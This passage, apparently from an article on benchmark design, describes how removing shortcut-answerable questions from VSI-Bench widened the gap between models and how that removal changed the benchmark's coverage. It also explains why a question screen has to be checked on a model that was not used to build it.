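|---|---|---|---|
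| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the improvement depends on which questions are removed. An automatic procedure modelled on AfLite raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. For the same model without fine-tuning, the revision raised the difference only from 10.8 to 11.0, presumably because that model had not learned the patterns.

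The revision also changed what the benchmark covers. It removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against treating the revised version as a replacement for the original.

Question writers also need to test a screen on a model they didn't use for screening. Before combining the options of their reading questions, Eltahir and colleagues dropped every question that at least two of three models could answer without the passage. Qwen3 8B, which was not one of the three, still got 33% of the remaining questions right without the passage, compared with 25% for guessing. Retesting the three screening models could not have revealed this, because the screen had removed most of the questions they could answer that way.
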